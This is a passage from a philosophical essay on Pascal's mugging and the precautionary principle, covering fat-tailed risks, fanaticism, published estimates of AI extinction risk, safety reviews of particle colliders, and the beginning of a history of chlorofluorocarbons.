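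Every quantity in the story is finite. When Pascal says he has doubts about infinite values, the mugger replies that his own powers are finite. So removing the infinity from the dismal theorem does not prevent a Pascal's mugging.

### How a fat tail differs from a mugging

A fat tail also gives rare events a large say in a decision, but how large depends on the tail index. Take a power law with a minimum loss of 1 and a tail index a above 1. The expected loss is a/(a − 1), and the part of it that comes from losses greater than L is a/(a − 1) × L^(1−a). The share of the expected loss that lies beyond L is therefore

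L^(1−a)

The table applies this to losses beyond 1,000. The last column shows how rare the events are that make up half of the expected loss.

| Tail index | Chance of a loss beyond 1,000 | Share of expected loss beyond 1,000 | Half of expected loss comes from the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 4 events |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 1 in 8 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,048 |
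| 1.01 | 1 in 1,070 | 93% | 1 in 2.5 × 10^30 |

A planner who ignored losses above 1,000 would underestimate the expected loss by about 3 percent at an index of 1.5, and by half at 1.1. Even at 1.1, losses that large are still about as likely as a once-in-2,000-years earthquake, which engineers can sensibly plan for. In the mugging, the entire expected gain comes from an outcome with a probability of 10^−16. Events that rare contribute about five millionths of the expected loss at an index of 1.5, and 3.5 percent at 1.1.

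As the index approaches 1, the difference disappears. At 1.01, half of the expected loss comes from events so improbable that nobody will ever see one. At exactly 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x, so the probability falls only as fast as the loss grows. Every tenfold range of losses, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, then contributes the same amount to the expected loss. Below 1, each range contributes more than the one before, and the mugger's condition holds.

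A tail index above 1 does not guarantee a finite expected disutility if disutility grows faster than the loss. If disutility is proportional to the square of the loss, a tail index of 1.5 for losses becomes 0.75 for disutility, and the expected disutility is infinite. Weitzman's theorem is the extreme case, since disutility there grows exponentially. A limit on the loss makes the expectation finite, whatever the index.

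The two cases also differ in the evidence behind them. Statisticians can estimate a tail index from moderately large losses, extrapolate, and later find out that they were wrong, whereas Pascal has no record of smaller magical gifts to extrapolate from. So an argument about a fat tail is Pascalian when the index is close to 1 or lower, or when the tail represents only ignorance and nobody can set a limit on the harm, but not merely because the tail is fat.

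### A catastrophe on each side

Manson's catastrophe principle is Pascalian because it requires precaution even when a catastrophe is merely possible. The many-gods objection is that the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. This objection applies to anyone who lists the disasters that could follow from permitting a technology but leaves out those that could follow from banning it.

Being more pessimistic does not help. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule that predictions of disaster should carry more weight than predictions of benefit, but Turner and Hartzell complain that he never specified how much more. A more basic problem is that the many-gods objection sets one prediction of disaster against another, and Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between them.

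A defender can reply that the two dooms need not be equally likely. Barrett writes in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities cancelled exactly in every case. He is discussing infinite values, but the point also holds for very large finite ones. Suppose that a new pesticide has 3 chances in 10^15 of ending civilisation and that banning it has 2 in 10^15. If 10^24 future lives are at stake, the difference is worth a billion lives, which strongly favours the ban. If the two numbers were swapped, it would favour permission just as strongly. But nobody could estimate either number to within a factor of a thousand, let alone tell which is larger. The many-gods objection is therefore still a serious problem for the argument, even if precaution and permission aren't equally good, because on bare possibilities the choice between them depends on a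 difference too small for anyone to detect.

In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson set out when such possibilities deserve attention. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and there is no reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other. Releasing a foreign species of earthworm is different because its effects are much more uncertain than those of leaving the soil alone. Hansson considers this asymmetry necessary but not sufficient for taking unknown dangers seriously. He also asks whether the activity is new in kind, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem or the atmosphere, whose balance people may be unable to restore.

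Hansson's conditions exempt the glue from the first section, whose effects stay close to where people use it. They would not exempt every novelty, and they leave some hard cases open, since a ban can also disturb a complex system, for example by withdrawing a fertiliser that feeds a country. Evidence for one catastrophe breaks the symmetry when there is no comparable evidence for the other. Physics supports the claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet, while the claim that a carbon tax will lead to nuclear war depends on a long chain of doubtful political events.

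This comparison eases the threshold problem. A regulator comparing two catastrophes can often judge whether the evidence for one clearly outweighs the evidence for the other, without deciding how much evidence a threat needs before it counts. This works only if the gap is larger than the error in the estimates. Otherwise, the regulator faces the same problem as with the pesticide.

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting it, and repairing it afterwards. It is easy to explain plausibly how banning a pesticide could cause famine, but much harder to explain how monitoring rivers or paying into a clean-up fund could cause a comparable disaster. The many-gods objection is therefore most damaging to the bans that strong versions of the precautionary principle recommend.

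### The devil's tickets

Breaking the symmetry does not settle how much a very small probability should count. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that any policy of refusing the mugger and everyone like him has a drawback. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 trades the holder dies that night, because the ticket, now good for 10^50,000 years, has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

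There are only three ways to respond. The first is to refuse a trade at some point, which means holding that a slight drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The second is to accept the last ticket, which they call recklessness and most other philosophers call fanaticism. The third is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

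Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for harms, which are what precaution is about. Someone who is timid about harms will at some point accept a risk of vastly greater harm in return for a slightly lower probability of harm, such as a 9.99 percent chance of losing a thousand inhabited planets instead of a 10 percent chance of losing one. This is extreme risk-seeking about the worst outcomes, which is the opposite of precaution.

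### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 as Nicolausian discounting. Monton's main reason is that people live only once. The usual case for maximising expected value is that it does well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until they win.

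Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this may be right for a person's own interests but is less persuasive in ethics. The state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, and the results of their low-probability gambles average out. This reply works for donations to charity but is weaker for a catastrophe that would end the series of decisions, because there would be no later decisions to average out the loss.

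Discounting also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way of spending those years has a probability close to zero, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this dependence on description inescapable. Beckstead and Thomas try a more careful rule that ignores only the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties. This rule gives an absurd answer near the threshold, where a chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for deciding which small-probability outcomes to keep will itself lead to either fanatical verdicts or circular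 preferences.

For fat-tailed hazards, the formula above gives the share of expected loss that a regulator leaves out by ignoring tiny probabilities. Ignoring the worst one-in-a-million events lowers the estimate of expected loss by 1 percent at a tail index of 1.5 but by 28 percent at 1.1, so a threshold that seems prudent for one hazard can leave out much of the expected loss from another.

Anyone who discounts tiny probabilities must also decide which risks to count together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends discounting, uses a seatbelt example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. A driver who ignored risks below that level and considered each mile separately would never wear a belt, although the lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. The essay concludes that people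 should judge repeated risks together, as a policy. This is sensible for driving, but it makes new technologies harder to exempt. Even if the risk from a single new chemical falls below any reasonable threshold, the risk from a policy of allowing all new chemicals may not. A discounter who adds up risks in this way cannot dismiss the unknown-tail argument because each disaster is unlikely on its own.

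The same essay also proposes a discount that increases smoothly rather than jumping at the threshold, and groups similar outcomes before applying it. The essay acknowledges that this method fails when there are two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before, because every outcome is too improbable to count and no two are similar enough to group. It calls such cases pathological, but they are very fat tails, and someone facing an unknown tail cannot assume that they won't occur.

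### Bounding value or accepting fanaticism

An alternative is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. A mugger then can't keep raising the value of his offer indefinitely, and Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* points out that standard axioms for expected utility usually require such a limit anyway. But the limit makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. If ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy contained enough happiness to bring the world close to its upper limit, saving a million people today would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations lived in misery and forged the records. If the records are genuine, the world is already near the limit, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost no value. It can therefore be better to take a long shot and help a few people in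 a way that works only if the records were forged, even though the limit was meant to avoid favouring long shots.

A lower limit has the same effect on harms. In a world that had already suffered enough to be near the limit, one more catastrophe would hardly count. But Kosonen notes that the verdicts still look fanatical if the limit is very far away, and the dispute over the dismal theorem showed how much can depend on where the limit lies.

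Wilkinson accepts fanaticism instead. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice. He distrusts intuitions to the contrary because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

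These findings count against neglecting a risk of 1 percent. They provide little evidence about a risk of 1 in 10^100, where no one has had the chance to learn from a mistake. Fanaticism also has formal problems, which Kosonen illustrates with the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at two happy lives and doubles with each additional toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing to any prize she could win. Suppose she holds a ticket for a slightly better version of the game. She can foresee that once she knows her winnings, whatever they are, she will pay $100 to exchange them for a new round of the ordinary game. To prevent this, she pays $50 now to keep her ticket, which she could have kept for nothing by declining every offer.

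Beckstead and Thomas add that, on weak assumptions, anyone reckless about finite prizes must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Applied to harms, this means accepting any finite loss to avoid even the smallest chance of an infinite one, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

Christian Tarsney defends an intermediate position, which a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls permissivism. On this view, people may accept or decline a long shot, because neither option is better. A government would then be permitted, but not obliged, to guard against a remote catastrophe. The unknown-tail argument needs governments to be obliged to act, and among these theories only fanaticism obliges them when the probability is tiny. If the probability is several percent, the choice of theory hardly matters, because no sensible version of any of them treats a risk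 that large as negligible.

### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

People who doubt the danger from AI sometimes compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects this comparison, and its argument depends on two different probabilities: that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that a particular measure will prevent one.

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified a failure to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more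 likely than the broader one, so these numbers are rough. The means were between 14 and 20 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

Forecasters with a good record on other subjects give lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, which it did in 2025, so their low figure may partly reflect an underestimate of how fast AI would improve. Even 0.38 percent is nearly 40 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

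Individual experts disagree far more than the medians suggest. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so he does not regard AI as an example of the problem. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. If such an impact occurs once every 100 million years, his comparison implies a probability of less than one in a million by 2100. If LeCun is right, the case for strong precaution against extinction from AI is Pascalian, or close to it.

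The chance that a project prevents a catastrophe is always smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites a conservative estimate, from Greaves and MacAskill, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000. With their figure of 10^24 future people, this is worth 10^19 lives, and an argument that relies on that number looks much like Pascal's mugging. But the case for the spending does not need to include future people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the essay's estimate of what it costs to save a life with bednets, a highly effective charity, which is about $4,000. The resemblance to a mugging is weaker still for a government that can reduce the risk by a whole percentage point. Daniel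 Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that dismisses such projects without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

All of this assumes that the probability estimates are meaningful. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they are guesses, because there is no class of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency and no established theory from which to derive a probability. A survey can show that many researchers take the danger seriously, which is some evidence that it is real, but it adds no independent evidence about how the catastrophe would happen.

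If the estimates are worthless, appealing to the size of the stakes weakens the argument. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. It quotes an argument that starts from the possibility that the number of happy minds might double with each fixed addition of energy. The argument's proponent would not bet on this, but suggests that a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough for it to dominate the calculation. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows where such reasoning leads. Its mugger, who needs no magic, approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint, relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will alter it.

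## Particle colliders and the demand for a causal mechanism

Anyone can invent a disaster and assign it a tiny probability, so several philosophers think governments should respond only to disasters for which someone can explain the causal mechanism. Particle colliders show why that explanation must also hold up when checked. Physicists worked out in detail how a collider might destroy the Earth, then argued that it would not, and their critics asked how much anyone should trust that argument.

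### How much explanation to require

Shue's *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* gives the most demanding version. It argues that governments must act against an uncertain threat if the possible loss is massive, prevention does not cost too much, and the loss is likely enough to take seriously. The loss is likely enough if people understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it to operate are accumulating, even if nobody can give a precise probability. Climate change meets this standard, because physicists know how carbon dioxide warms the planet and its concentration is rising. Nobody knows of any way that all the world's oxygen could suddenly combust, so that possibility does not meet it.

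Turner and Hartzell complained that the Wingspread wording of the precautionary principle leaves "threat of harm" undefined. Hartzell, later writing as Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, filled this gap for catastrophes with Shue's two requirements, that the mechanism be well understood and that the conditions for it be accumulating.

Others require less. Gardiner asks only that the outcomes be "realistic" and does not say what makes a threat credible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, and he judges those arguments by criteria such as coherence, simplicity and analogy with known cases. Under this standard, a plausible threat can still be almost impossible. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*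 quotes a rule that asks for a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe.

Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, point out that such requirements combine the strength of a causal claim with the quality of the evidence for it. A regulator might know for certain that one activity has a 30 percent chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have only weak grounds for thinking that another has an 80 percent chance. It is not obvious which activity deserves the stricter rule. Resnik accepts a very weak causal claim if science supports it, while Shue insists on good evidence.

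The two therefore disagree about colliders. The main worry was that a collision might create a dangerous form of matter. Physicists had serious theoretical reasons to think such matter could exist, so the threat was plausible in Resnik's sense. It did not meet Shue's conditions, because nobody understood this matter well and nothing was accumulating. But Shue offers these conditions as sufficient for action. If they were also necessary, a poorly understood mechanism would never justify precaution, and scientists could take greater risks the less they knew. Even climate change would only partly qualify, since Shue thinks the conditions for its most extreme outcomes are not yet accumulating. A test for exempting harmless technologies must therefore set weaker conditions for precaution than Shue's.

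### How a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the alarm to a published letter meant to reassure people who worried that RHIC might make a black hole. In it, the physicist Frank Wilczek said this was not credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing something called a strangelet. He thought a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

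Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Even on generous assumptions, a RHIC collision would fall short of the necessary concentration of mass by a factor of 10^22. The second was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and if so, a violent enough disturbance might shift a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

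The third was the strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and in 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. The strangelet would then be positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth, which could continue until no ordinary matter was left within reach.

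For this to happen, strange matter has to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it have to last long enough to come to rest, their stable form has to have a negative charge, and a collider has to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, and some of them conflict. Stronger forces between the quarks would push the charge towards negative but would also tend to break the matter apart. A negative strangelet is also harder to make because it needs more strange quarks. One with about the mass of 20 protons needs 12 strange quarks for a charge of +4, but 22 for a charge of −1. Strangelets are also cold objects that would have to form in an extremely hot collision. Jaffe and colleagues estimated from data on how nuclei form in collisions that it would take about 10^46 collisions to make one such negative strangelet, while RHIC was going to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions.

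### Collisions in nature

The theory might be wrong, so physicists also looked for evidence that similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting each other and every planet and star for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues updated a calculation that Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983. They calculated that about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, had happened near enough and long enough ago for a resulting vacuum decay to have reached the Earth by now. Since no such decay has reached us, they divided RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^47 to get a chance of at most 2 × 10^−36 that RHIC would set one off.

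Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way. Two beams that collide head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. But a cosmic ray that strikes the Moon throws its products forward, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this and derived several bounds on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life, depending on which lunar collisions they counted as comparable to RHIC's. The last column shows each bound multiplied by a world population of 6 billion.

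| Lunar collisions counted as comparable | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Gold with iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 | no limit |

The more closely natural collisions resemble RHIC's, the rarer they are, and the closest match gives no bound at all.

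In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) based their risk estimate on stars instead of the Moon. Strangelets from collisions in interstellar space would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions that astronomers would see. They used the observed rate of such explosions to put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10^−8.

Both bounds have loopholes, and *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) examined several of them. The Moon provides no evidence if strangelets form only in gold collisions, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the colliding pair. The stars provide no evidence if strangelets survive for a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start growing at RHIC, but decay long before a star can form. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no empirical bound was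 fully satisfactory on worst-case assumptions. They relied on theory instead, and remarked that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that later advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's case against black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that radiation directly.

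CERN commissioned *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Those collisions are equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times. Cosmic-ray collisions with all the stars in the visible universe are equivalent to about 10^31 programmes.

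A charged black hole would stop inside the Earth at any speed, so if cosmic rays could make them, billions would have built up there by now. A fast neutral one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore assumed the worst case, in which black holes never evaporate, carry no charge and become trapped in the Earth. How fast they would grow depends on the crossover radius, the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, growth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral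 ones, but astronomers know of many such stars at least a billion years old. Every possible radius falls into at least one of these ranges, and those between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall into both.

This argument is stronger than the lunar one because it assumes that the standard theory fails. It still holds only up to a certain energy, so *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the astrophysical analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

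Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) identified a different weakness in arguments from survival. People can only find that their own planet has survived, however often catastrophes destroy others, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. For strangelets and black holes, other planets and very old stars can serve as evidence instead. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because no sign of it could reach us before the decay itself. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if it were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Taking natural triggers to be at least 1,000 times as frequent as artificial ones, they put the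 risk from colliders below 10^−12 a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a strangelet cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. A planet that forms late is therefore as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date is not evidence about the danger. This objection is much weaker against vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the age argument only for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 on conservative assumptions.

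### How small a risk is small enough

In the first version of their Brookhaven review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that no sane person would find such a bound on the destruction of the Earth comforting. Even Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10^−8 allows for 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. After his criticism, Jaffe and colleagues tightened their bounds, withdrew the reassurance and declined to say what risk was acceptable. By then the government had approved the experiment, partly on the basis of the original version.

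Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which call for reducing the risk until it is below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to an accident that would kill everyone, the same standard allows a risk of about 10^−15 a year, or 10^−22 if future generations count.

These figures treat the risk as equal to its upper bound. Kent recognises that the true risk may be zero, but he thinks this is the right way to judge a bound that has to provide reassurance by itself. His criticism defeats the claim that the cosmic-ray bounds were enough on their own. He does not address the theoretical case against strangelets, which Jaffe and colleagues came to present as the main argument.

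Physicists had faced a similar question during the Second World War, when some at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The proposed mechanism was a chain reaction in which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release enough energy to make others fuse. According to Kent, Emil Konopinski and colleagues argued convincingly from established physics in a 1946 report that no such reaction would spread, but they acknowledged a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. They gave no numerical estimate of the risk. Yet in 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been willing to accept a chance of up to three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

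### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that an expert report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should usually believe in a higher figure, because the report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

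P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the second term is one in a million. The risk is then a thousand times what the report says. The correction would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent, but almost any mistake raises an estimate that is close to zero.

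One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to about 0.3 percent. Errors also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would add. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of collider risks below 10^−40. No single argument can support such a low number unless the catastrophe would be almost as improbable if the argument were flawed.

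If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must stay below 1.5 × 10^−7. If the chance of a flaw in the 2008 safety case is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues considered it overly bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety case should not be treated as final.

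A second, independent argument greatly lowers the estimated risk. The table assumes that each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, that any sound argument rules out the catastrophe, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if every argument is flawed.

| Independent arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
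|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−3 | 10^−6 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 8 |
| 3 | 10^−9 | 10^−12 | 0.008 |

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for making their case with three successive arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep a charge and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. If they are also neutral, the survival of old stars shows that they are harmless. But real arguments share assumptions. If all three had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together, adding more arguments of the same kind could not bring the risk below 10^−7, or 800 expected deaths.

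### Whether the formula condemns everything

The argument that a new glue is harmless might also contain a mistake. With the numbers from the first example, the glue would have a one in a million chance of ending the world, and the unknown-tail argument would again apply to every technology. Ord and colleagues raise this objection using the example of dropping a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. This is the same symmetry as in Hansson's bridge example, and it also exempts the glue. They add that their method could go wrong only if decision theory were flawed. That is too confident, because a correct formula still gives a wrong answer if an input is wrong.

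The most doubtful number is the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. Ord and colleagues are right that nobody knows it for the LHC, but that is no reason to set it high. It should be the probability someone would give after discarding the faulty argument and keeping everything else they know. When string theory undermined Wilczek's case against black holes, Hawking radiation and the evidence from old stars were still reasons to think the LHC safe. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the loopholes in the strangelet bounds, even if real, would not make a dangerous strangelet any easier to produce. The mistake at Castle Bravo was dangerous because the designers were setting off a reaction they knew would work and were wrong about its size, whereas nobody has ever detected a strangelet. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the risk that the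 formula adds in the first example falls from 10^−6 to 10^−12.

Under the formula, the unknown-tail argument therefore still applies mainly where someone has named a mechanism and only one argument counts against it. But naming a mechanism is easy. Dar and colleagues observe that an ad hoc hypothesis can always defeat a safety argument, and an opponent of glue could invent one. Witten proposed strange matter fifteen years before anyone worried about RHIC, so it was not ad hoc in this way. The assumptions that defeat the lunar bound look much more ad hoc. Physicists had no reason to think that strangelets form only from gold, only at RHIC's energy and only at rest, except that this would explain why the Moon has survived. On this view, a mechanism fails the check when only such assumptions can save it. Some cases are borderline, such as a strangelet that decays before it can reach a star,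 which Jaffe and colleagues found contrived but less unphysical.

*Big bang, low bar* addresses the same complaint, that heeding tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything, and answers that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. This works well for colliders, where the physicist who publicised the concern about strangelets also helped to show why they were not a danger, but it helps less where experts remain divided.

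Even a mechanism that fails the check leaves some risk, and a strict enough limit would still forbid the technology. An argument with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed meets Kent's limit of 10^−15 a year only if the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below 10^−11. Hardly anyone could defend such a fine judgement. To the complaint that limits like his would halt many human activities, Kent replies that it is premature until someone identifies which ones. But he concedes that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the probability of this need not be small compared with 10^−15. At that level nobody can tell whether running the collider or cancelling it carries the greater risk, so the collider is exempt by the same symmetry as the pencil.

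All this applies only to mechanisms that somebody has proposed. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, for decades before anyone proposed a mechanism by which they damage the ozone layer.

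## Chlorofluorocarbons and harms whose mechanism was found late

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began selling them in the 1930s as safe refrigerants, and nobody explained how they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. For about four decades, a regulator who applied the mechanism test strictly would have had no reason to object to them.

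### From safe refrigerant to the Montreal Protocol

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as sulfur dioxide, ammonia and methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, describe how Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley for a replacement that was stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Midgley's team worked through the periodic table and settled on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Commercial production of R-12 (CCl₂F₂) began in 1931 and of R-11 (CCl₃F) in 1932. By the 1980s manufacturers were also using CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams and cleaning solvents.

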